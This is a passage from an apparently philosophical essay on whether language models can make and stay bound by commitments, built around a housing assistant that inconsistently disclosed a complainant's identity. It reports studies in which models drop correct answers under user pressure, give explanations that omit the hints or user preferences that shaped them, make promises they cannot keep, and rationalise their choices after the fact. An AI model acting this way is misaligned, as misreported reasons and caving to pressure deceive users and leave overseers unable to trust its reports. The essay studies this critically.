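The next prompt used the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but didn't fundamentally change its view of bans, and compared AI companions to social media, gaming and dating apps, which governments regulate rather than ban. It also made stronger claims than before, including that manipulative targeting exploits lonely people for profit. Muhammad thinks this should have affected the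 claim about autonomy, because a choice that a company has manipulated is a poor example of a free choice. Claude didn't revise that claim or explain why such exploitation calls for regulation rather than a ban.

Muhammad then told Claude to take it as given that long-term studies had found that AI companions significantly increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. Muhammad asked whether this conflicted with Claude's claim about comfort and whether the policy should change. Claude agreed that such evidence would "directly contradict those benefits" and would weaken the premise that adults were making informed choices. It had opposed bans, but now said they might be justified if the harms were serious, widespread and impossible to mitigate. But it never said that its claim about comfort was false, and it kept treating the studies as hypothetical.

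In the table's terms, Claude qualified its conclusion and withdrew nothing. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments without fully revising its own. This seems harsh on the last answer. The studies were hypothetical, and a careful person might also have said "if that's right, then bans look more reasonable". Evidence that AI companions do harm overall also doesn't refute the claim that they can comfort some lonely people, as alcohol can. Muhammad's criticism of the previous answer is better, because in that answer Claude itself asserted the point about exploitation and still let the autonomy claim stand.

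The test is only one conversation with one model. Random token sampling could explain why the model made no withdrawal, and a slightly different prompt might have produced one. Experiments across many models and conversations are a much better guide to how models respond to challenges.

Muhammad considers the objection that many people would have hedged in the same way. Muhammad replies that people's failures are lapses within a practice that can correct them, since others can later hold a speaker to what she said. Muhammad cites Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by a single individual could by itself make her a player in the game. But if Brandom is right, a clean withdrawal would not have made Claude a player either, and the three prompts could not have settled the question however Claude had answered them.

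### Matching a rule and being bound by it

A tenant who never plays music after eleven, because she is always asleep by ten, conforms to the noise rules without following them. Brandom argues that this distinction is lost in a view he calls regularism, which treats following a rule as just behaving regularly in a way that fits it. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) applies this criticism to language models. Sambrotta argues that they have learned which words tend to follow which, so their outputs fit the norms of reasoning, but they don't treat those norms as binding. On this view, a chatbot that takes back a claim under challenge is simulating a retraction. Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit no speaker to anything.

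According to Sambrotta, fine-tuning a model on human feedback falls short of the correction children get from adults when learning to talk, because adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. Sambrotta therefore also rejects the suggestion that models are partway to asserting things, as toddlers may be.

Part of the difference Sambrotta describes is in how adults regard the child, and people who train models could in principle come to regard models the same way. Sambrotta would say that the model still lacked responsiveness to norms as norms, but also holds that nobody can infer such responsiveness from outputs alone. Calling the learning statistical does little to show that a model lacks it, because a system might learn from statistics which claims support or exclude which others. The criticism of regularism also applies to people.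 Any record of what someone has said fits many different rules, so a human speaker's regularities don't show that she is bound by one of them either.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, drew a similar distinction, but one that a system's behaviour could test. He distinguished norm conformance from norm participation, which involves offering norms as reasons, asking for them and disputing them. If you say "there is a tiger" and I think it's a leopard, we can argue about whether it has stripes or spots, and you can also ask who says that this is how to use the word. Schlangen thought that the systems of 2022 could only conform. In his opening example, he asked GPT-3 which of two objects in front of the screen was green, and it replied that the colour green is refreshing and vibrant. Current models can argue both about the animal's markings and about who decides how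 the word is used. But Schlangen also denied that systems can take on commitments because they cannot "suffer the consequences". He concluded that the organisations deploying them must take on the commitments themselves.

### Standing that other people confer

Fenoglio thinks it is a mistake to look for a missing capacity, because a commitment is a position in a practice. When a person talks to a model, only the person judges whether an output is correct, and only people answer for what happens when someone acts on it. The output has whatever standing people give it by taking it up, so an output that nobody reads has none. Fenoglio thinks this holds however capable the model is, and better models only make it easier to forget.

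If standing comes from scorekeepers, users may seem to have already given it to chatbots, since they say "but you told me earlier" and expect a correction. But people can also keep score on someone who cannot respond. Brandom works out what Leibniz's and Hegel's claims commit them to in light of things they never knew, though neither can defend himself or take anything back. Muhammad applied this method to Claude.

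Habermas complained that Brandom's scorekeeper is like a juror, who assesses what the lawyers say to each other without having to reply, and Brandom accepted this as broadly fair. Wanderer thinks Brandom needs more than a juror. Silence counts as refusing a challenge, rather than ignoring it, only because the challenge is addressed to someone. Readers can therefore give Hegel a score, but they can't challenge him. If answerability required only a score, the conferred view would make answerability far too easy to grant, since people could confer it on the dead or on the association's recorded script.

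Fenoglio avoids this result by requiring reciprocity. Participants must assess others as well as be open to assessment, and must bear the consequences when they lose an entitlement. But this requirement makes it too easy to deny that something is answerable. Suppose the assistant points out that the tenant has given two different dates for the meeting, and asks which she means. It appears to be keeping score on her. Fenoglio would have to reply that the assistant has only produced text that she takes as a challenge, because something with no position in the practice cannot keep score. That reply is circular, because one of his grounds for saying that the assistant had no position was that it did not keep score.

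On this view, it is also hard to see how refusing someone standing could be a mistake. English law once prevented married women from making most contracts in their own names, so a wife's promise didn't bind her in law, however capable she was. But the rule was unjust, partly because she could understand and keep a contract as well as her husband could. Her abilities didn't give her standing, but they gave other people a reason to grant it. A language model may have no comparable abilities, but the example suggests that such abilities matter to whether it should have standing.

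Answerability therefore seems to require both a recognised position and the ability to do what the position demands. The housing association has both, because the law recognises it as the tenant's landlord and its staff can read her complaint, compare the two conversations and change the policy. If the staff all left, it would still be her landlord, but nobody would reply to her letters. The assistant can respond to her objection while the conversation lasts, but nobody has given it a position in which it owes her anything. The association could announce that any reason its assistant gives one tenant holds for all of them, keep a record of those reasons, and let tenants ask for them to be reconsidered. The next day's disclosure would then breach a commitment, but the commitment would be only the association's unless something in the assistant could also be bound by it.

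## Whether the reasons a model states are its own

A speaker can follow all of Brandom's rules while giving reasons that had no influence on what he did. This matters if answering for a decision requires citing the reason he made it, but not if citing a reason that would justify it is enough.

### A judge who decides before lunch

Suppose a judge hears a landlord's claim to evict a tenant, and by lunchtime she is sure the landlord should lose. Over the next week she writes her reasons, which are that the eviction notice gave the wrong date and that such a notice has no legal effect.

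On one view, a judge has answered for a ruling if the reasons she gives for it are good. The landlord in the case needs to know whether the law supports the ruling, and an appeal court can check this from the text without knowing what she was thinking when she decided. Whether the ruling is correct doesn't depend on whether she remembers how she reached it or gives a sincere account of her thinking.

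The opposing view looks stronger if the judge really ruled against the landlord because he reminded her of her ex-husband. If he now proves that the date on his notice was right, she will look for another fault in it. He can refute every reason she gives without changing the ruling. Her reasons also mislead the next landlord, who dates his notice correctly and expects to win.

A condition about the present seems to accommodate what is right in both views. The judge need not have thought of the date before lunch, but her ruling must now depend on it, so that she would change the ruling if the date turned out to be correct. A judge with two sufficient grounds could lose one and rightly keep her ruling, so the condition applies to her grounds taken together. Some judges do change a result when they try to write the opinion and find that their reasons don't support it. This condition is easier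 to check for a language model than for a judge, because researchers can alter one consideration, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet would object that this test wrongly assumes a model has decisions of its own. On Keshet's account, only an agent that can bear commitments is morally responsible. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something for the agent itself and not just for an observer. It must also be able to take its actions as its own. For example, someone who promises to return a book and doesn't can later recognise that she failed and admit the failure as hers. Keshet identifies these capacities with the kind of free will that responsibility requires, and concludes that language models, which lack them, are not responsible for anything.

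A model that picks its tokens at random could have replied differently, so it may look as if it chose its reply. Keshet answers that random picking makes the reply less predictable but doesn't make the model its author. This is right, but it doesn't show that the model makes no choices. Even when the software always takes the most probable token, which removes the chance, the output still varies with what the user wrote. If a model chooses at all, it must do so in the calculation that makes one reply much more probable than another.

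Keshet argues separately that that calculation only reproduces statistical patterns in text. In Keshet's view, even a reasoning model that writes several explanations and keeps the most common one has not endorsed it. Keshet supports this partly by claiming that training consists of predicting the next token and never involves sampling, which is true only of the first stage. Developers also train reasoning models by having them sample whole answers and rewarding the good ones, so the patterns the models learn include which lines of reasoning succeed. Keshet's case therefore depends mainly on intrinsic intentionality.

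### Starting from what models do

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think it is plain from using ChatGPT that it understands questions, answers them, corrects its mistakes and gives arguments for what it has said. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They point out that we credit other people with minds on similar evidence, without first examining their neurons.

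They accuse many sceptics of what they call the "Just an X" fallacy. A model may predict text, but it doesn't follow that it *just* predicts text, in the same way that a van Gogh is made of pigment in oil but isn't just pigment in oil. Keshet's description of models as mappings from inputs to outputs could be accurate and still leave room for beliefs and reasons.

Other sceptics say that models lack something that thought or speech requires. Cappelen and Dever call this the Game of Lacks and give two replies. The first is that the supposedly missing thing is sometimes unnecessary, because some people or animals manage without it. The second is that when it is necessary, we can infer that a model has it from what we see the model do. Suppose a detective has Smith's signed confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun, while most people in the area don't.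 The detective should conclude that Smith probably owned one. Likewise, they argue, if answering questions requires understanding, and we can see ChatGPT answering questions, we should conclude that it understands.

Cappelen and Dever use both replies against intrinsic intentionality. For example, a woman called Alex believes that quarks come in three colours. She learned the word "quark" from other people, so the content of her belief came from outside her, but the belief is still hers. Keshet could reply that the thought still means something *to Alex*. Cappelen and Dever say little about this, partly because they deliberately leave consciousness out of their book.

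The backwards argument is only as strong as the observation it starts from. The housing assistant produced a sentence about privacy that supports the refusal, but we can't tell from the sentence whether the refusal depended on privacy, just as the landlord can't tell from the written opinion whether his case depended on the date. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about everything, the assistant might misstate its reasons, as other cognitive agents do.

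### A correct trace and a wrong answer

Experiments can test the dependence directly. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions and then challenged each answer eight times in the same conversation. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to experts or popular opinion, or suggested a wrong answer, but none supplied evidence. They used 700 questions from each of three sets: general knowledge, harder multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, and school mathematics.

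They examined questions that a model first got right and later got wrong, and checked whether the reasoning trace at the first wrong answer still reached the correct one. In one example, Qwen3-32B, an open model, had answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found, and the user only asked "Are you sure?" The trace worked through the options again and settled on C, which was correct, but the model then answered D.

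The table shows how often the trace was still correct when the answer first went wrong.

| Model and setting | General knowledge | Harder multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 50.7% of 67 cases | 50.0% of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning on | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, reasoning written as part of the reply | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 |

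On the mathematics questions, Qwen's rate was 32% of 25 cases, perhaps because the last line of a calculation is usually the answer. Li and colleagues attribute the split to the separate channel for reasoning. Their evidence is good for Qwen but thin for the other two models, which rarely changed a correct answer. A language model judged what each trace had concluded, and GPT-4o repeated this for 100 of the split cases. It agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

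The researchers also looked at the probabilities Qwen gave to each answer letter immediately after its trace. In 84% of the split cases the correct letter was the most probable, and its average probability was 0.82. They infer that something later in the process overrides the trace, especially when the user has suggested a particular wrong letter. Some of these cases may instead be due to chance. When the correct letter has a probability of 0.82, sampling still picks another letter almost one time in five, and the researchers had selected cases in which the wrong letter came out.

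Whatever the cause, the reasons in these traces did not control the answers. A person might also work out that the answer is C but say D to please someone, and we would say she had a good reason and failed to act on it. It is less clear that Qwen had settled on C. When the researchers had the model rewrite its answers to match its traces, accuracy fell on both multiple-choice sets, because by then the traces contained the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

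### What explanations leave out

Researchers have spent longer studying the opposite failure, in which an explanation omits something that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons. Anthropic later built on this work by giving reasoning models hints about the answer, and found that their explanations often left out the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 open-weight models, found that reasoning traces were least faithful about hints that exert social pressure. Faithfulness rates were 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to defer to someone.

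Mentioning an influence is also different from admitting to acting on it. A trace might mention that the user is conservative and then present the case for a conservative position as if on its merits. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted only traces that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material a software tool had fetched, such as emails or notes. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the clue arrived. Every model recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and also less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

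Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because their traces became less open about clues in the user's message. These results are worrying for tenants, since a housing assistant would get much of its information about them from records that software fetches. If a note in a tenant's file called them difficult and this made the assistant less helpful, its trace might well not mention the note's influence.

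Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a way that comes close to the condition for the judge. Each model played a professional who could check safety evidence before launching a system, usually at some cost, and had to explain its choice. Where a model had skipped the check, Tafveez changed one feature of the situation and asked again:

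- **Removing the cost of checking** led the models to check in 91–100% of cases, and 97–100% of the new explanations mentioned the change.
- **Saying that a named report might exist**, instead of offering a vague set of records, reversed 48–80% of decisions. Only 20–68% of explanations mentioned it.
- **Raising the stated chance of a problem to 70%** reversed 30% of Sonnet's decisions, though 92–97% of its explanations mentioned the higher figure.

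So when these models cited cost, their decisions often did depend on it. The wording about the report also strongly influenced their decisions, but many explanations left it out. Tafveez treats the third result as a mismatch too, but a person can truthfully say that she noticed a higher risk and still thought it too low to matter. Tafveez also chose cases in which each change was likely to matter, so the percentages show what can sway these models but not how often it does.

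A model can also resemble the judge in reaching its decision before it has finished giving reasons. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about its next move in a simple maze and made it choose at once. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. Where the model stated a decision in that reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled beforehand, typically about 500 tokens earlier. But the preference had switched six times on average before settling, and when the researchers substituted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice followed the substitute. The first half of the reasoning therefore seems to help determine the choice, while much of the second half may be more like writing up the judgment.

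Some of the evidence is encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that observers predicted a model's behaviour on related inputs better when they had its explanations, so an explanation may help the next landlord predict what the model will do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. A model needs such reasoning for a hard calculation but probably not for refusing to name a complainant, so the finding gives the tenant little reason to trust the sentence about privacy.

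### People misreport their reasons too

In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position could have mattered. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

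Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4. She gave it a word problem about ordering pizzas, which it worked through in steps to the correct answer, 39. When she asked how it got there, it described the steps accurately. She then made it answer the same problem in one short sentence, and it answered 61. This time its explanation reached 41 and then 64, and never accounted for 61. Nagel thinks people, too, can report reasoning that they carried out explicitly and still remember, but tend to make up an account of how they reached a snap judgement that was wrong.

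These findings defeat the argument that a model has no reasons because it misreports them. By that standard, the shoppers would have had no reasons either. Cappelen and Dever reply in this way when someone sets a standard that people also fail. The findings also excuse a speaker who honestly doesn't know what caused a decision.

They do not excuse holding on to the reason after someone has shown that it made no difference. A shopper who learns about the effect of position can admit that she has no grounds for preferring the right-hand pair. They also don't justify relying on a model's explanations without checks, because we don't rely on people's explanations that way when much is at stake. Courts, for example, require written reasons and allow appeals. Nagel also cites evidence that people generally decide more accurately when they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves.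 A housing association may use the same model for all its tenants, so a blind spot in the model could affect any of them, while a judge's blind spot affects only the cases she hears.

### Endorsing a policy and reciting it

The assistant's reason for refusing may have come from a policy that its developer wrote and trained it to follow. Whether the assistant endorses that policy or only recites it is a separate question from who has to defend it. The policy's origin doesn't settle this, because people can endorse what they were taught. A housing officer may have learned about confidentiality from a staff handbook, and most people learned honesty from their parents. A fluent defence doesn't settle it either, since an officer can memorise the handbook for an interview without endorsing it.

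Someone who endorses a policy understands its purpose, and can therefore apply it to cases its wording doesn't cover. Suppose a housing policy says never to name a complainant, because neighbours might retaliate. If the tenant he complained about asks which flat the complaint came from, an officer who accepts the reason will see that the flat number would identify him as surely as his name. If he has already spoken about the complaint at a public meeting, she will see that his identity is no longer secret and ask whether he still needs protection.

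Endorsement should also depend on the policy's merits. To test this, one could give another instance of the same model the opposite policy, or a plainly bad one, such as naming complainants only if they are behind with their rent. If it defended that policy just as warmly, its support would depend on the text it was given, whatever the policy's merits. An officer might apply a policy she dislikes, but she could say that she dislikes it. Rewording a policy without changing its content should not affect whether the model endorses it, and Tafveez's result about the named report suggests that current models could fail this test in close cases.

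Keshet's example of reciting is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. Keshet offers no experiment to show that models lack this ability. A fair test would put both statements in one context and ask the model about the conflict. The model might reply that people should keep promises except in emergencies, and then apply that rule consistently to new cases, even when the user disagreed. Keshet, like Sambrotta, would call this only a better simulation.

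Cappelen and Dever think that a good enough simulation of an ability can be a way of having it. They compare Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's posture, with an imaginary mathematician who proves theorems by watching his audience's faces after each line. Hans could manage only a few tricks, but the mathematician can prove almost anything this way, so they count him as a real mathematician. They may be right about mathematics, but he would be a poor model for endorsement, because he would write down a bad step if his audience liked it. An officer who endorses the privacy policy has to be able to defend it to a tenant who disapproves, and she is still bound by it when she deals with the next tenant.

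## What in a language model could stay bound by a commitment

The officer's duty to the next tenant lasts overnight because she does, and nobody has to ask which part of her is still bound in the morning. With a language model, it is hard to say what would be bound. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, lists six capacities that something needs in order to be answerable for its claims about the world:

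1. It can guide itself by the norms of the practice it is taking part in.
2. It can turn its experiences into commitments about how things are.
3. It can preserve those commitments over time, as part of one continuing standpoint.
4. It can notice when they conflict with one another or with new evidence.
5. It can revise them when they prove mistaken, and is motivated to do so.
6. It can give other people an account of all this when they ask.

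In Rousse's example, someone sees a food truck's window shut as the rain starts and concludes that the truck is closed. If the sky clears and the window reopens, she should be ready to withdraw the claim.

The first two capacities can operate in a moment. The third is persistence, and the remaining three depend on it, because a speaker can't notice a conflict with a claim, revise it or explain it once no trace of the claim remains. The list doesn't specify how long a commitment has to last, but that seems to depend on how long other people may reasonably come back with questions. The claim about the food truck matters until the customer has eaten somewhere else, whereas a tenant might appeal against a refusal months later.

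Rousse requires an artificial system's commitments to persist across interactions, and concludes that current language models clearly fail this requirement because each new conversation normally starts fresh. Rousse also objects that a model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" is only adjusting to its input, not withdrawing a claim because it turned out to be false.

These are separate objections, and stored memory might resolve the first without affecting the second. The first also can't show that a model is never answerable for anything, because a witness who dies an hour after giving evidence could still answer for it during that hour. If the assistant can't answer for its refusal even while the tenant is talking to it, the reason must be something other than the shortness of the conversation.

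### Keeping to something for the length of a conversation

Models may not commit themselves even for that long. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person who plays fairly picks an object and keeps to it, but a model that has only the visible conversation to go on never picks one and gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits those answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

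Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the characters that models present. They compare a model to an improvising actor who keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the scene goes on. They think the model has no true voice behind these characters and that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the assistant's appeal to privacy is part of playing a housing assistant, and it binds the model no more than a promise made on stage binds an actor.

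But role play can have real effects. If an improviser takes your coat as part of the scene and gives it to someone in the front row, you no longer have your coat. Likewise, the assistant really did tell the second tenant who had complained. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a model can send emails, the difference between playing an agent and being one begins to look "a little moot".

They also wrote about models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and noted that a model could easily play the game properly by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can now write it in their reasoning trace. But Henselmans and colleagues found that the trace is often missing from the context on later turns, so an object recorded only there could be lost before the next question.

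Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that more than the visible text carries over from one token to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in the key-value cache and draws on them for every later token. Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions when it makes its prediction at the 101st token. Some of what these links carry resembles a plan. Researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and asked for a rhyming second line. They found a representation of the word "rabbit" already active before Claude began the second line, which was about hunger and ended with a starving rabbit.

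So a model can settle on something before writing it and then write it, at least for a line of verse. But in the game, regenerating the answer produced different objects, which shows that nothing had fixed the object beforehand. The tenant's case is easier because the assistant's refusal and its reason were both in the text. The assistant therefore had a record of its position for the rest of that conversation, whether or not it treated the position as binding.

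### Whom the tenant means by "you"

When the tenant says "but you told me it was private", "you" could refer to several things. The table compares five of them. A parallel copy is another instance of the same model running at the same time.

| Candidate | In a new conversation | In a parallel copy | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights are the same, but hold no trace of what the assistant told her | Every copy uses the same weights and has the same general tendencies | The developer has replaced them, and a trained tendency may or may not reappear |
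| Instance | It has ended, and the new instance starts without its commitments | Each instance has only its own commitments | It ends, even if the conversation goes on |
| Conversation | It survives only if she can reopen it | A duplicated conversation contains everything up to the split and nothing the other copy adds later | The text survives, and the new model reads it from the beginning |
| Persona | Its name, manner and general values return, but its particular promises don't | Many copies can present it at once | It returns only as far as the new model behaves in the same way |
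| System with stored memory | Saved commitments return if the software retrieves them | Copies share whatever they save to a common store | The records survive, but the new model may use them differently |

The weights are a poor candidate because they don't change when the assistant makes or withdraws a commitment. Training could give a model a lasting tendency to protect people who complain, but that resembles an upbringing more than a promise, because the tenant can't release the weights from it or add to it.

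In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which surgery separates employees' memories of work from their memories of home. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he prefers the conversation to any particular piece of hardware partly because successive messages may go to servers in different states. He prefers it to the instance because a product may switch models partway through a conversation.

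The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists except the transcript and some similarity in the weights, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* answers him with Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on hardware around the world. The post holds that such virtual entities are as real as ordinary ones. That seems right about the cart, which keeps a reliable record of what you have chosen. But something can persist and respond to what you do without owing you anything. If your order never arrives, for example, you complain to Amazon and not to the cart.

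Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a product switches models. The new model can't use the old one's cache, so it must build its own from the transcript. If the switch came in the middle of the verse, the new model might not be planning to use the word "rabbit". They conclude that a new mind takes over, if there are minds here at all. When the same model moves to another server, it rebuilds almost exactly the same states, so they see no such break.

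This dispute matters less if the question is about commitments. An officer who takes over a colleague's cases does not take on the colleague's thoughts, but she does have to deal with the refusal recorded in the file, because they both work for the association. Reading the file isn't enough to bind her, since a temp who opened it by accident would know its contents but owe the tenant nothing.

Tenants would probably choose the persona, since they know the assistant by its name. Beckmann and Butlin take this suggestion seriously. They cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and found that the models' internal states differed mainly in how close each role was to the default helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a character that claimed to be conscious. When they asked the model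 who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. After they altered its stored states for its own earlier replies, without changing the text, it called itself a language model every time. One view they consider is that all the activity in which a model presents a given persona belongs to a single mind.

If that view is right, the two tenants were dealing with one mind, but it couldn't find out on the second day what it had said on the first. Having the same character in both conversations doesn't carry particular commitments from one to the other. A change of character doesn't cancel commitments either. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his skull. People who knew him said he was no longer Gage, but he kept his memories and would still have owed any money he had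 borrowed.

The remaining candidate is the system with stored memory. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls the claim that a model has promised not to do something again "technically empty", because the model can't store the promise without outside records. Providers who want a lasting history have to keep it in databases and logs. Even then, two instances might offer the same repair appointment to different tenants before either had saved its offer. And if each user has a separate memory, as is typical, the first tenant's objection won't reach the second tenant's conversation. The association would need a shared record of the reasons its assistant gives, perhaps with the tenants' names removed.

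### An officer with a diary

Leighton objects that a statement retrieved from stored memory is only more text, and this objection would apply to such a record too. To test it, suppose an injury has left the housing officer unable to form new memories. Every evening she writes down what she decided that day, whom she told and why, and every morning she reads it. When the second tenant asks for the name, the officer checks her diary and finds that she withheld it yesterday for privacy reasons, and that the first tenant raised an objection she hasn't dealt with.

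This officer seems answerable for the refusal. She can defend it, or conclude that the objection was sound and phone the first tenant. She doesn't remember refusing, so Rousse's third capacity can't reasonably require her to have kept the commitment in her head, only that it be available to her and that she treat it as hers.

The officer would still be bound by her promise if she lost the diary and forgot it. The tenant could still demand an answer, but the officer couldn't give a proper one until somebody reminded her what she had said. The tenant might do this by bringing in a letter the officer had signed. The tenant could also paste her old conversation with the assistant into a new one and ask it to explain the difference. However, the officer can recognise her own signature, while the assistant may be unable to tell a real transcript from an edited one. Researchers have planted false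 memories of earlier answers in models' contexts. The association could check its logs to find out whether the transcript was genuine.

The diary weakens Leighton's objection, because an entry in it is also only ink until she acts on it. The entry matters because she counts it as a reason against giving out the name and, if she decides to give it out anyway, sees that she has something to put right with the first tenant. A model with access to records and a way of contacting tenants could do the same, and we can test whether it does so reliably.

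The diary doesn't fully remove the objection, because Leighton also requires a system to identify the earlier reasoning as its own. The officer has good grounds to do this, since she wrote the entries herself and still has the same job. A stranger who found her diary could follow every line without being bound by any of them. An instance that reads yesterday's log might be like the officer or like the stranger. We can't tell which from the text of the log, since a stranger would read the same words.

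### An association whose staff have all changed

An organisation's rules determine who is bound by its old commitments. Suppose that twenty years ago a housing association agreed in writing to let a tenant keep a shed on shared land. Everyone who worked there at the time has since left. The current staff may dislike the shed, but the agreement still binds the association, and they have to deal with it because they act on the association's behalf. No one has stayed at the association for the whole twenty years, so answerability over time doesn't seem to require a single mind that lasts throughout.

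One could reply that the association's commitments are only a way of talking about what its staff have to do. List (2019) argues instead, in *Group Responsibility*, that some organised groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. Much of his argument depends on how groups reach decisions.

Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant was forced to confess. The first judge thinks that the evidence was inadmissible but that nobody forced the confession. The second thinks the reverse. The third rejects both grounds. If the judges vote on the result, they will grant a retrial by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground separately, both grounds will fail two to one, and there will be no retrial.

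The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the procedure determines what the court decides and affects whether it can answer for the decision. A court that votes on the result orders a retrial although a majority rejects each reason for ordering one. A court that votes on the grounds has a reason it can state and defend, even though two of its three judges personally favour a retrial. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have attitudes of its own. Critics reply that members may vote strategically to get the result they want, in which case the group's supposed attitudes are the work of individuals.

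The same kind of conflict can arise between decisions made months apart. Say the association's board has three members. In January, a majority votes that complaints are confidential. In February, a different majority votes that a flat number is enough to identify someone. In March, the board votes on whether staff should withhold flat numbers. Only one member accepts both earlier claims, and the other two vote no. The board has now rejected a conclusion that follows from its earlier decisions, although no member has been inconsistent.

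The board could avoid this by adopting a rule that its past decisions, and whatever follows from them, stand until it formally overturns one. Staff would then have to withhold flat numbers, and a member who objected would have to say which earlier decision was wrong. The minutes preserve the commitments, and the rule requires the board to resolve any conflict between them. Together, the minutes and the rule do for the board much of what Brandom's scorekeepers do for one another.

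Software could follow a similar procedure for the assistant. It would record each reason the assistant gave and compare every new draft with the record. If the assistant was about to disclose a name it had withheld the day before, it would have to point to a relevant difference or withdraw one of the answers. If it withdrew the refusal, the software would notify the first tenant. A member of staff might have to approve any withdrawal that affected other people.

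Such a system would go a long way towards meeting Rousse's requirements of preserving commitments, detecting conflicts and revising in response to error. Rousse also requires revision to happen when the error comes to light, rather than through later retraining, and a shared record would allow that. But the record wouldn't give the system a motive to get things right, and Rousse warns that without one, a system might smooth over a conflict in whichever direction was statistically convenient. Organisations do this too, but some of their staff usually care whether the reasons are good and can object when they aren't.

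The main weakness in the comparison is that the procedure combines existing judgments, and philosophers dispute whether an instance of a language model makes any. Pettit's judges understand the grounds they are voting on, and each could defend her own vote. If an instance makes no judgments, the record would contain only outputs. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats groups and AI systems as parallel cases of non-human agents with goals, and asks whether both can reason about norms and bear responsibility themselves. If an AI system could do these things, a log might serve it as the diary serves the officer. Otherwise the log would only store records, as the association's filing cabinets do.

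### Promises about tomorrow

A simpler requirement concerns promises. Someone who promises to do something later has to be around to do it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied what happens when users ask assistants for things that lie beyond the current exchange, such as a reminder the next morning. They take their definition from earlier work on software agents. A commitment is a tuple, or ordered list, of six items:

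c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. If the assistant tells the tenant that at nine tomorrow it will remind her about a gas inspection, the assistant is x, the tenant is y, and the reminder is α. The condition φ is that it is nine o'clock, δ might be the hour before the engineer arrives, and ρ is the tenant telling the assistant that she doesn't need the reminder.

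The researchers call a commitment empty if nothing in the assistant's tools or software could carry it out. An assistant that runs only when the user writes to it can't remind her of anything at nine, so its promise to do so is empty when it makes it. They wrote or collected 293 requests and tested them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

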